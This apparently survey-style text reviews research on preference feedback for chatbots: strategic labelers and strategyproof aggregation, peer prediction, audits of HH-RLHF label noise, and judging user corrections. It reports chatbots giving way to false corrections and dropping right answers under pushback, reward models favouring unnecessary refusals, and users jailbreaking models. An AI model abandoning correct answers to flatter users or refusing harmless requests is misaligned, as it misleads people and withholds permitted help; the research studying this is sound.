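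Proposition 3.4 shows how much harm one strategic labeler can do under Pessimistic Social Welfare. In the worst case, with enough data, the learned policy has W ≤ ε while the best policy has W ≥ BL − 2ε, for any ε > 0, where B and L are the maximum lengths of θ and φ. The labeler causes this by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, and gains only ε. The proof sums the rewards instead of averaging them, which changes the scale but not the conclusion.

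Strategyproofness can also greatly reduce welfare. By Theorem 3.5, any strategyproof method with k labelers has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k, where suboptimality is the best achievable W minus the W of the learned policy. By Corollary 3.6, its welfare in the worst case is at most 1/k of the optimum, so with five labelers it may achieve only a fifth. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries, under which a strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship, a choice between two fixed options, or a random mixture of such rules. A dictatorship does badly when each labeler's favourite reply is worthless to everyone else, but all of them share a second choice that is almost as good. It then picks a reply worth 1 to one person over a reply worth nearly 1 to all k.

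Kleine Buening and colleagues then make stronger assumptions, which allow a method based on medians. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates it uses. For a system that gives single replies, it works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's θ_i from that person's own comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate.
3. Pick one θ from each region and take their coordinate-wise median. Collect the medians for all possible picks.
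4. Score each policy by the lowest welfare it would have under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The method assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the average features a policy can produce fill a hyperrectangle (a box in any number of dimensions). Training can then set each feature anywhere in its range regardless of the others, which rules out the worst case in Theorem 3.5. The best policy moves each feature to the top or bottom of its range, depending on the sign of the median. Each labeler effectively votes up or down on each feature, so exaggerating doesn't change the result.

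If the operator knew every reported θ_i exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. In practice it has to estimate them from noisy choices. Theorem 4.1 therefore states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains at most

constant × κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by misreporting. The coefficient κ_i is smaller the better the labeler's comparisons cover everything that a policy might produce. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound if coverage stays the same.

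Theorem 4.2 bounds the loss of welfare when everyone is honest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality is at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × c

where c is the coverage coefficient for the optimal policy alone, taken from the labeler with the worst coverage. Because the second term contains k, having ten times as many labelers requires about a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that term from growing.

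The first term relies on the labelers' median θ being close to their mean, which fails when a minority feels strongly. A rule that gives no extra weight to exaggerated reports also gives none to strong feelings that are real. Suppose 60 percent of people mildly dislike humour, with a value of −0.1, and 40 percent love it, with a value of 1. The mean is 0.34, so humour would raise average welfare, but the median is −0.1, so the method removes humour however many labelers take part.

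*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies another strategyproof rule, random dictatorship. The operator picks a contributor at random and does what that person would want. A contributor's report matters only if they are picked, so they have no reason to lie. The rule can do arbitrarily badly when a small group has strong preferences and the majority has weak opposing ones. But it lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies.

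Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled training becomes strategyproof as people's choices become fully predictable, if the training questions match those the system faces in use. This is consistent with the example with four drafts, because their model assumes a system whose choices reflect vote shares, whereas the example has a single winner. Since developers usually train chatbots to favour high-scoring answers, the incentive to misreport probably remains in practice.

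### Paying for honesty without a known answer

Charging people for their influence can also encourage honest reports. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers a platform that fine-tunes one model for several groups and uses payments to keep their reports truthful. A standard charge equals the loss that a person's report causes everyone else. In the example with brevity and warmth, the lie leaves the second labeler worse off by 1/2. Charging the liar that amount would leave them with 1/4, less than the 1/2 they get by being honest. This might work for business customers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and a company could hardly charge people for giving a thumbs-down.

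Peer prediction is meant for contributors who care about their pay and not about the resulting system. It scores each person's answers by comparing them with another person's. Suppose Alice and Bob label chatbot replies as acceptable or flawed, and each finds 80 percent acceptable. Bob has a 40 percent chance of finding a reply flawed when Alice does, and a 15 percent chance when she finds it acceptable. If they earn one point for each match, Alice can expect to earn the most by calling every reply acceptable, because even when she sees a flaw, Bob probably doesn't.

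The peer truth serum, one of the rules that Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, analyse, divides the payment by how common the answer is. A match on "acceptable" pays 1/0.8 = 1.25 points and a match on "flawed" pays 1/0.2 = 5. If Bob is honest, Alice can expect these payments:

| Alice's real opinion | She reports "acceptable" | She reports "flawed" |
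|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06 | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 |
| Flawed | 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75 | 0.40 × 5 = 2.00 |

Honesty earns the most points in both rows, and nobody had to know which replies were really flawed. But if Alice and Bob both write "flawed" every time without reading anything, each earns 5 points per reply, while honest work earns an average of 1.25. Neither would gain if only one of them stopped, so this is also an equilibrium. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) acknowledges that the rule has equilibria in which everyone gives the same under-reported answer.

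Under correlated agreement, another rule that Zhang and colleagues discuss, Alice gains a point when she and Bob give the same answer on the same reply, and loses one when her answer on one reply matches his on a different reply. Always writing "flawed" then earns zero, and honesty earns 0.08 on average. But Alice and Bob could agree to call every reply over 200 words flawed. If half the replies are that long, they will match on every shared reply and on half of the mismatched pairs, and earn 0.5 on average. *TrueReview* (2016), a proposal for reviewing published papers, explains that this kind of collusion is unavoidable without an independent measure of quality, because reviewers could agree to review a paper as if it were another one.

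The Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that turn out more common than people collectively predicted. An answer's score is

log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30 percent of people prefer detailed replies but the average prediction was 20 percent, that answer scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. If the other 70 percent prefer short replies and the prediction was 80 percent, theirs scores −0.13. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more others to share it, so they also expect their own answer to be more common than predicted. Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, it doesn't penalise people for being in the minority. But it adds a second question to every rating, and its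 guarantee assumes that the other respondents are honest and that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites laboratory work in which participants told the truth more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction payments. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees apply to the average score and can fail when contributors earn a bonus for passing a threshold. In the example, if only a score of 5 earned a bonus, Alice would get it 20 percent of the time by always writing "flawed" and 8 percent of the time by being honest. Turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize solves this, but makes pay depend more on luck and less on effort.

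Recent work on AI has used only parts of this theory. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models rather than human contributors, in order to evaluate and train them. It calls the assumption of shared prior beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use, and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace it. Liu and colleagues design bonuses for human preference annotators, based on measures such as how consistently they answer repeated items. They compare each bonus with an ideal contract under which the company could observe quality directly. With n now the number of ratings checked, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the bonus rises steadily with measured quality, but only as 1/√(n log n) if the bonus is a fixed sum for passing a threshold. These contracts address laziness, but an annotator who always exaggerates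 in the same direction would still collect the full bonus.

### Real contributors

The theory fits a small panel of paid, identified annotators much better than the public. Peer prediction works by adjusting payments, so it can't influence unpaid users. The median method needs many comparisons from each person, but someone who clicks once supplies only one, which reveals almost nothing about their preferences over dozens of features. The company also can't use the median method once it has removed the link between ratings and users.

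A user who gives a single rating has little reason to lie. One rating in a million changes almost nothing, and someone who doesn't know the other ratings or how they are combined can't easily work out which lie would help. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations don't reflect a settled preference, so the user may not have one to misreport. Strategic feedback is a bigger concern on small panels and on topics with few ratings, such as the restaurants in one town.

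Fake accounts can shift the median even when every report is honest. In the first example, the person who wants a bluntness of 7 could open four more accounts and honestly report 7 from all five. The nine reports would be 4, 5, 5, 6 and five 7s, with a median of 7. Random dictatorship would pick this person five times in nine. Peer prediction is also vulnerable to fake accounts, because one owner can coordinate them perfectly. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) proves that truthful reporting in peer prediction withstands coordinated groups only up to a threshold size. An operator that doesn't know how many accounts each person has can't tell whether a group has passed that threshold.

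Attackers may also have rewards outside the scheme. In the table, Alice loses about 0.31 points by calling an acceptable reply flawed. If a point is worth ten cents, that is about three cents. A restaurant owner would willingly pay that to mark down a reply that recommends a competitor. Strategyproof training allows for people who care about the outcome, but it only removes their reason to misstate what they want. Someone who wants the chatbot to disparage a competitor can say so truthfully, and the method will count that preference like any other. Research on making training robust to flipped labels avoids the question of motive by assuming that some fraction of the data is corrupt.

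## Audits of collected ratings: error, noise and real disagreement

Training methods that allow for corrupt ratings need an estimate of how many are corrupt. Auditors estimate this by checking ratings against a second judgement from new annotators, experts or other AI models. Much of this work examines HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Its training set contains about 160,800 comparisons in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers.

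### How much of HH-RLHF is wrong

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared crowdworkers' choices with the scores of eight leading reward models. All eight agreed with the crowdworker on 37.1 percent of comparisons, four to seven agreed on 37.2 percent, one to three on 18.7 percent, and none on 7.1 percent. Most of the models disagreed with the crowdworker on just over a quarter of all comparisons, and on 39 percent of those about harmlessness.

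Reward models make mistakes too, so Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the comparisons again and explain their answers. In one comparison, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker had preferred the advice to talk to the dog and "let it tell you what it needs" to a suggestion of a bed and toys. Where every reward model and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed 64 percent of the cases to plain mistakes like this one. The new annotators could also say that both answers were bad, and they often did when judging harmlessness. A forced choice means little when, for example, both answers explain how to cheat in an exam.

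Later audits used other standards. For *RLTHF* (2025), researchers flipped the labels that conflicted with their own model's output, about which they reported 25 percent in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons. In both cases, training on the flipped labels improved a chatbot more than training on the originals, so the flips probably corrected more labels than they made wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39.0 percent, compared with 3.6 percent in HelpSteer, another human-rated dataset.

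Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that clash with those of similar comparisons. For each comparison in HH-RLHF, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They then showed a language model one of these neighbours at a time, with its recorded label, and measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to the crowdworker's choice in the original comparison. They treated a comparison as suspicious if the average change was unusually large in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then examined each of the 8,500 most suspicious comparisons alongside the neighbour that contradicted it most. It found fault with 32.4 percent of them, compared with 14.9 percent of a random sample.

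| Audit of HH-RLHF | Standard | Share of labels in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Fewer than four of eight reward models agree | 26% |
| *RLTHF* | The project's own model disagrees | 25% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | The paper's own noise estimate | 39% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini finds fault, random sample | 15% |

A disputed label isn't necessarily wrong, because the standard has errors of its own. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the standard is wrong on a share s, and the two kinds of error are independent, they disagree on a share

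d = e(1 − s) + s(1 − e)

Suppose the crowdworkers' labels disagree with the standard 25 percent of the time. If the standard is wrong 10 percent of the time, 19 percent of the labels are wrong. If it is wrong 20 percent of the time, only 8 percent of them are. These errors in the standard make the labels look less accurate than they are. Errors that the standard shares with the crowdworkers make the labels look more accurate, because they never show up as disagreement.

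Song and colleagues' check on their own standard suggests that s is not small. They had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat Gemini's work on the dataset's test comparisons. Any two of the three models agreed on 60 to 68 percent of the comparisons, and all three agreed on 48 percent. Gemini had reported 191 wrong labels, of which only 38 were confirmed by both of the other models. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

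Cleaning the data helps slightly. Song and colleagues trained one chatbot on the original labels and another after reversing or deleting the labels that Gemini rejected. Accuracy at predicting the choices in the unaltered test data rose from 68.5 to 69.0 percent. On the 142 test comparisons whose labels Gemini had reversed, the best cleaned version gained 3.5 points, or five comparisons. Repeating the last stage of training five times produced a similar gain, so it is probably not due to chance.

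A third chatbot did almost as well, at 68.8 percent, after the researchers deleted nearly all the suspicious comparisons without checking them with Gemini. Of the 8,344 comparisons discarded, Gemini classified 4,969, or six in ten, as sound. Losing those did little harm here because the dataset was very large and the researchers had exempted the prompts that were least like any others. In a small dataset, the same filter could delete most of what people had said about a rare topic.

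### What attentive raters overlook

Checks for careless raters miss the mistakes that careful raters make. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by chatbots, while another group scored the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting what the user had written lowered it much less.

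Inattention explains little of this. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different prompt, and people rated it below the proper answer over 97 percent of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad general impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its details.

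In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed chatbots to write either authoritatively or cautiously, without telling the raters. They also checked 300 examples of each kind for errors themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores would probably learn to favour a confident tone. Current chatbots avoid many of the mistakes that those of 2023 made, but the bias may well persist because it comes from the readers.

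Some tasks have an objective standard, but people may not apply it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) covers two sets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The simulator's programmed reward contradicted the human choices in 60 percent of cases in one set and 55 percent in the other. Random choices would contradict the reward only about half the time, so people may have been judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked.

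### Complaints and praise in conversation logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from a website where people test chatbots against each other, and WildChat from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. They labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. Across both collections, complaints were common and praise was rare.

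*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found far less feedback in WildChat than Liu, Zhang and Choi did. An AI model classified 10,000 follow-up messages as 82 percent neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. *WildReward* counted only explicit reactions as feedback, whereas Liu, Zhang and Choi also counted rephrased requests and questions about missing information as negative feedback. Software also misses much of the feedback. When Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini search the conversations they had labelled, it found only about 36 percent.

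Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones. Some LMSYS users tried to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

Users who complain about a chatbot's answer often say what was wrong with it, and Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether that information helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers, either with the complaint included or from the original request alone, and trained two small chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8.

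One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Training on complaints teaches a chatbot to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely. For example, one user may ask for a summary and then complain that it has no dates, but other users may not want dates in theirs.

Peng and colleagues got better results by using the logs to train a reward model. They collected 186,000 answers labeled by how satisfied the user seemed, and the model performed about as well on standard tests as models trained on conventional comparisons. Some users had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request, so before training, the researchers used an AI model to search for these complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 percent of the data.

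With this small correction, the smaller of their two reward models scored a justified refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4 percent of test cases, up from 28.5 percent without it. But the corrected model also favoured unnecessary refusals more often. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent, though its overall accuracy improved.

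An operator could easily miss this problem in a summary of its logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that refusals made up less than 3 percent of chatbot responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints. They concluded that users mostly complain about poor answers. That is true of the average complaint, but it leaves out a small group of complaints that have a large influence on safety.

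### Who gives feedback

Most users never rate anything. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that 372 Google developers using an AI coding assistant over nine weeks rated about 200 of 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6 percent. Hearts on Meta's chatbot were even rarer. Nam and colleagues also used an AI model to detect sentiment in what the developers typed, and found it in about 8 percent of turns (about 7 percent negative and 1 percent positive). They suggest that people complain because they need a better answer but have nothing to gain from giving praise.

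This kind of self-selection can make ratings unrepresentative even if every rating is honest. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 100 annoy the user, 850 are adequate and 50 delight the user. If people rate 5 percent of the annoying answers, 4 percent of the delightful ones and 0.1 percent of the adequate ones, the operator receives five thumbs down and about three thumbs up. More than half the ratings are negative, although only a tenth of the answers were annoying. A new version that made 400 of the adequate answers slightly better might not change the count.

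People who stop using a product also stop giving feedback, so if unhappy users are more likely to leave, the remaining feedback will, over time, make the product look better than it is. Nam and colleagues found that developers who didn't return in the second month had tended to express more negative sentiment in the first, though the correlation was only 0.15 and people leave for many reasons. The study also excluded anyone who had made ten requests or fewer, so it can't show what put off people who tried the assistant once.

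Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size and found that models consistently did better when their data came from ten times as many users. An operator could therefore limit how many ratings it takes from its most active users, but this wouldn't add the views of users who don't volunteer ratings. To learn what they think, the operator could ask a random sample of users to rate an answer and compare the results with the volunteered ratings. Some would decline, but the operator would know how many.

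### Is disagreement an error?

Many projects treat disagreement as a sign that someone made a mistake. They take a majority vote, have annotators discuss the item until they agree, or drop it. The evidence for this view includes the plain mistakes in HH-RLHF and how often people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues checked two datasets for inconsistency. In PRISM, the typical person's scores for two very similar exchanges differed by 15 points or more in 56 percent of cases. In the other dataset, someone rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. It is hard to see either score as a considered opinion that a developer should preserve.

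Others argue that disagreement between raters is often informative. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who study crowdsourced labelling, have long criticised the assumption that every item has a single true label. Jury learning, a 2022 method, predicts how individual annotators would label an item and lets the operator choose whose predicted votes should count. Researchers who study diverging preferences in chatbot ratings object that a reward model trained only on majority labels can't distinguish a contested choice from an obvious one.

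Yeh and colleagues' audit also provides some of the best evidence for this second view. When their three annotators failed to agree, plain mistakes caused only 2 percent of the cases. In 37 percent, the annotators saw the same flaw but differed on how serious it was. In 29 percent, they valued different things, such as a direct answer or a follow-up question. Another 28 percent were matters of taste, such as whether to suggest shopping or a trip to the zoo to a user whose interests nobody knew.

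Mistakes were therefore common where all eight reward models opposed a label, and differences of opinion were common where the new annotators split. When Yeh and colleagues cleaned the data, they flipped labels that no reward model supported but kept comparisons that seemed to reflect differences in taste or priorities. However, they had deliberately given the annotators no strict definition of a better answer, so some of these differences may have come from the vague question. The format of the question also matters. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the scores that two answers received conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60 percent of comparisons.

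### Testing whether disagreement is real

Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and checking whether clearer instructions settle disagreements between annotators. They imagine a project in which annotators separate factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. Almost everyone would call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual. But people would probably disagree about a sentence that expresses pity for some men and ends with "Bless them!", and Kraus and Kroll expect the answers to vary with the annotators' backgrounds.

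Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's joke about a religion is offensive, and 60 say yes. The operator explains that it wants to know whether the joke insults believers, not whether it is funny. If 95 people then give the same answer, most of the disagreement was about what the question meant. If the split stays at 60 to 40, the operator can ask the same people again a week later. Those who change their answers probably had no settled view.

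If most people give the same answer when asked again, the operator can check whether the split follows stable groups. Suppose half the participants are believers, and 80 percent of them find the joke offensive, compared with 40 percent of the others. With 50 people in each group, the 40-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reporting only the 60 percent average would hide that most believers object and most other people don't. The operator should choose the groups in advance and confirm the pattern on other jokes, because trying twenty ways of dividing people will often produce one large gap by chance.

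These tests can mislead. Very detailed instructions may produce agreement by replacing people's own judgement with a rule, as happened with the television coders at UCLA. A real difference, such as a taste for short answers, may not follow demographic lines, so the operator has to check whether the same individuals keep choosing the same way. A group may also hold a false belief as consistently as it holds a value.

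### What auditors cannot check

Expert standards also contain errors. Hosking and colleagues served as the experts in their own experiment and acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. AI models may share biases. Song and colleagues found that three other chatbots disagreed with the human label on about 37 percent of all test comparisons, but on 73 to 83 percent of those where Gemini had judged the label wrong. The human labels may be wrong, but the researchers say that shared preferences among the models may explain part of the result. New labels from a panel of people could help settle the question, but the audit collected none.

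Many datasets also lack the information needed to test whether disagreement is real. HH-RLHF records one choice per comparison and doesn't identify who made it, so nobody can check whether that person would choose the same way again or belongs to a group that sees the matter differently. Ghafouri and colleagues used less common datasets because people rarely rate the same output twice in the popular ones.

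Most companies keep their ratings private. Nam and colleagues could publish totals from Google's logs but not the logs themselves, so outsiders can't recheck their labels. Public audits still depend heavily on old data. In 2026, Song and colleagues examined choices crowdworkers had made by 2022 between answers from much weaker chatbots. Companies may since have trained their annotators better, or the errors may have become harder to see as the answers improved. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the ratings companies use now.

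## Judging suggested corrections

A suggested correction usually shows an auditor what the user disliked, while a thumbs-down leaves the auditor to guess. Google Translate collects both in one panel. According to Google's *Submit Translate feedback*, users can rate a translation as good or poor, give a reason for a poor rating, such as unintended meaning, and submit a better version.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much each level of detail adds. They planted faults in chatbot answers and asked two AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, to improve them. The table shows how often each model fixed the fault.

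| Feedback the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, explaining the fix helped about three times as much as saying that something was wrong. (Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7 percent without feedback and 77.9 percent with full feedback.)

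The same detail makes a false correction more dangerous than a false thumbs-down, which makes one answer a little less likely. Whatever the chatbot writes instead may be harmless. But an operator that trains on a false correction teaches the chatbot to write an error word for word. Voting also offers less protection, because hundreds of people may rate the same answer but they seldom suggest the same replacement. The operator therefore usually has to judge each correction on its merits.

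### A procedure for assessing corrections

One of the planted faults makes a good test case. A chatbot tells a user to clear old accounts out of a database with the command `DELETE FROM users`. This deletes every account, because the condition that limited it to inactive ones is missing. Suppose Priya suggests adding `WHERE status = 'inactive'`. Tom says that DELETE only hides accounts and that the right command is `TRUNCATE TABLE users`, and he links to the database's manual. The operator could assess both corrections in six steps:

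1. Identify the disputed claim. Priya disputes which accounts the command deletes. Tom disputes whether it deletes accounts at all.
2. Check the evidence. Priya offers none, but an engineer can see that the command has no condition. Tom's link is genuine, but the page he links to only explains that TRUNCATE empties a table. It doesn't support his claim about DELETE.
3. Test whether the change fixes the fault. On a copy of a table with 70 active and 30 inactive accounts, Priya's version leaves the 70 active ones. Tom's leaves none, just like the original.
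4. Test for new faults. Priya's version should also leave accounts with no recorded status alone, and it does. Tom's version adds a danger in MySQL, a common database system, where an administrator can cancel a DELETE before committing it but can't cancel a TRUNCATE.
5. Decide whether the correction holds for everyone or only for this user. Anyone who wants to delete some accounts and keep others needs a condition. The column name "status" may be peculiar to Priya's database, so the chatbot should tell other users to substitute their own.
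6. Record the decision, with the original answer, the correction, the test results and the reason. The operator accepts Priya's correction and rejects Tom's. If Tom appeals, or another account sends the same claim, the next reviewer can see why.

Reviewers may be tempted to skip the second step when a correction comes with a source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied physicians who answered medical questions with advice from an AI model. When the advice had a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92 percent when it did not. Reviewers may react the same way to a citation from a user.

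The fourth step matters because a correction process can damage correct text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system in which an automated verifier challenged claims in medical answers and the system rewrote them until the verifier stopped objecting. An audit of 160 cases included 59 real errors, of which the system cleanly corrected 38 and did harm in four others. In a further 15 cases, the system turned a correct claim into an error. The end of the verifier's objections was also a poor sign of success, because it sometimes stopped objecting only when a claim had become too vague to refute.

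Many sincere corrections, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, fail the fifth step. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected complaints from real conversations and asked Gemini 3 Flash which ones should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It selected 47.9 percent, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1 percent of the verdicts in a sample. The operator could store the other complaints as preferences of the people who made them, but a chatbot shouldn't apply stored statements everywhere. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether chatbots do this, for example by checking whether they let a memory about a user override their judgement of a fact.

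### Why an AI judge missed the better revision

Operators receive too many corrections to test every revision by hand, so they may ask an AI model to test them. The study of planted faults by Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The researchers took 500 difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty copies of each answer. One copy swapped a cause with its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name with a related one, and one reversed a logical condition. Human annotators checked 64 of the 2,000 copies and confirmed that 92.2 percent of those were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the feedback, imitating a user who had noticed the fault.

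A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the revisions in two ways. First, it used the feedback to check whether each revision had fixed the fault. These judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) and produced the fix rates in the table. Second, it compared pairs of revisions, one made with feedback and one without, but wasn't shown the feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the revision made without feedback in 37.8 percent of pairs and the one made with feedback in 27.2 percent, and called the rest ties. For Qwen3-8B, it chose the revision made with feedback more often, by 51.2 to 34.3 percent.

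These results don't necessarily conflict. Gemini 3 Flash fixed most faults without help, so both revisions were often correct, and the one made without feedback may have been better in other ways. The researchers looked at the 205 pairs in which only the revision with feedback had fixed Gemini 3 Flash's fault. The judge should have preferred that revision every time, but did so in only 54.6 percent of these pairs, compared with 80.9 percent of the 574 such pairs from Qwen3-8B.

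The judge could spot the same kinds of fault when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to its faulty copy in at least 96 percent of comparisons for each kind. Two revisions also differ in layout, length and tone, which can cause a judge to miss that a command lacks a condition. Such style changes made up a larger share of the changes in revisions made without feedback, while revisions made with feedback had more changes in content.

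The faults in the 205 pairs were also unusually hard, since Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix them alone, and a related model may well have the same weaknesses. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision made with feedback was correct. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct revision in 87.7 percent of pairs when it could fix the fault itself with or without feedback, but in 72.2 percent when it needed feedback to fix it.

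An operator should therefore show the judge the correction and ask whether the revision deals with it, instead of asking which revision is better. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users' complaints of little use because a reward model gave higher scores to answers rewritten without them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the wrong kind of comparison explains this result too. This is plausible, but the new experiment tested revised answers, not chatbots trained on them.

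The results from 1,000 real complaints are in the same direction but much less certain. Feedback appeared to raise the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen3-8B, but the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa of 0.24).

### How often chatbots accept false corrections

All the planted feedback was meant to be true, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI models recognise a false correction. Other researchers have tested this by telling chatbots that their correct answers are wrong.

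In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable models on 500 medical questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they replied with a plausible false claim. The models accepted the false claim 6.99 percent of the time, ranging from 0.41 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. GPT-OSS-120B also judged the responses, so it may have scored its own too leniently, though its verdicts overall agreed closely with human raters' verdicts.

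The models accepted 9.01 percent of false claims from users who said they were physicians, compared with 5.05 percent from laypeople. Citing several fake clinical guidelines lowered the rate from 8.69 to 5.67 percent, and the models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the evidence more closely when it contradicted an answer they had already given. But fake sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim in the user's opening message. Including the verified answer in the instructions lowered the rate after a challenge only from 7.80 to 6.30 percent.

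A chatbot that never gave way would do perfectly on this test and be useless for finding its own mistakes. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, therefore measured how models respond to true suggestions as well. They used multiple-choice questions and compared ten models, six of which appear here:

| Model | Drops a right answer after a false suggestion | Adopts the right answer after a true suggestion |
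|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

SmolLM3-3B did whatever the user suggested, so its agreement is no evidence that a suggestion is true. Even GPT-4o's agreement means little if most suggestions are false. Suppose false suggestions always target right answers and true ones always target wrong answers. If half of suggestions are true, about 91 percent of those GPT-4o accepts will be true. If only one in ten is true, the share falls to 52 percent.

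Newer models also differ widely in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They measured how often a model reversed its verdict on a short moral scenario after pushback, minus how often it did so when simply asked again. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's reversal rate rose by 38.1 points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Claude Opus 5's rate didn't change in either case. A reversed moral verdict isn't necessarily an error, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

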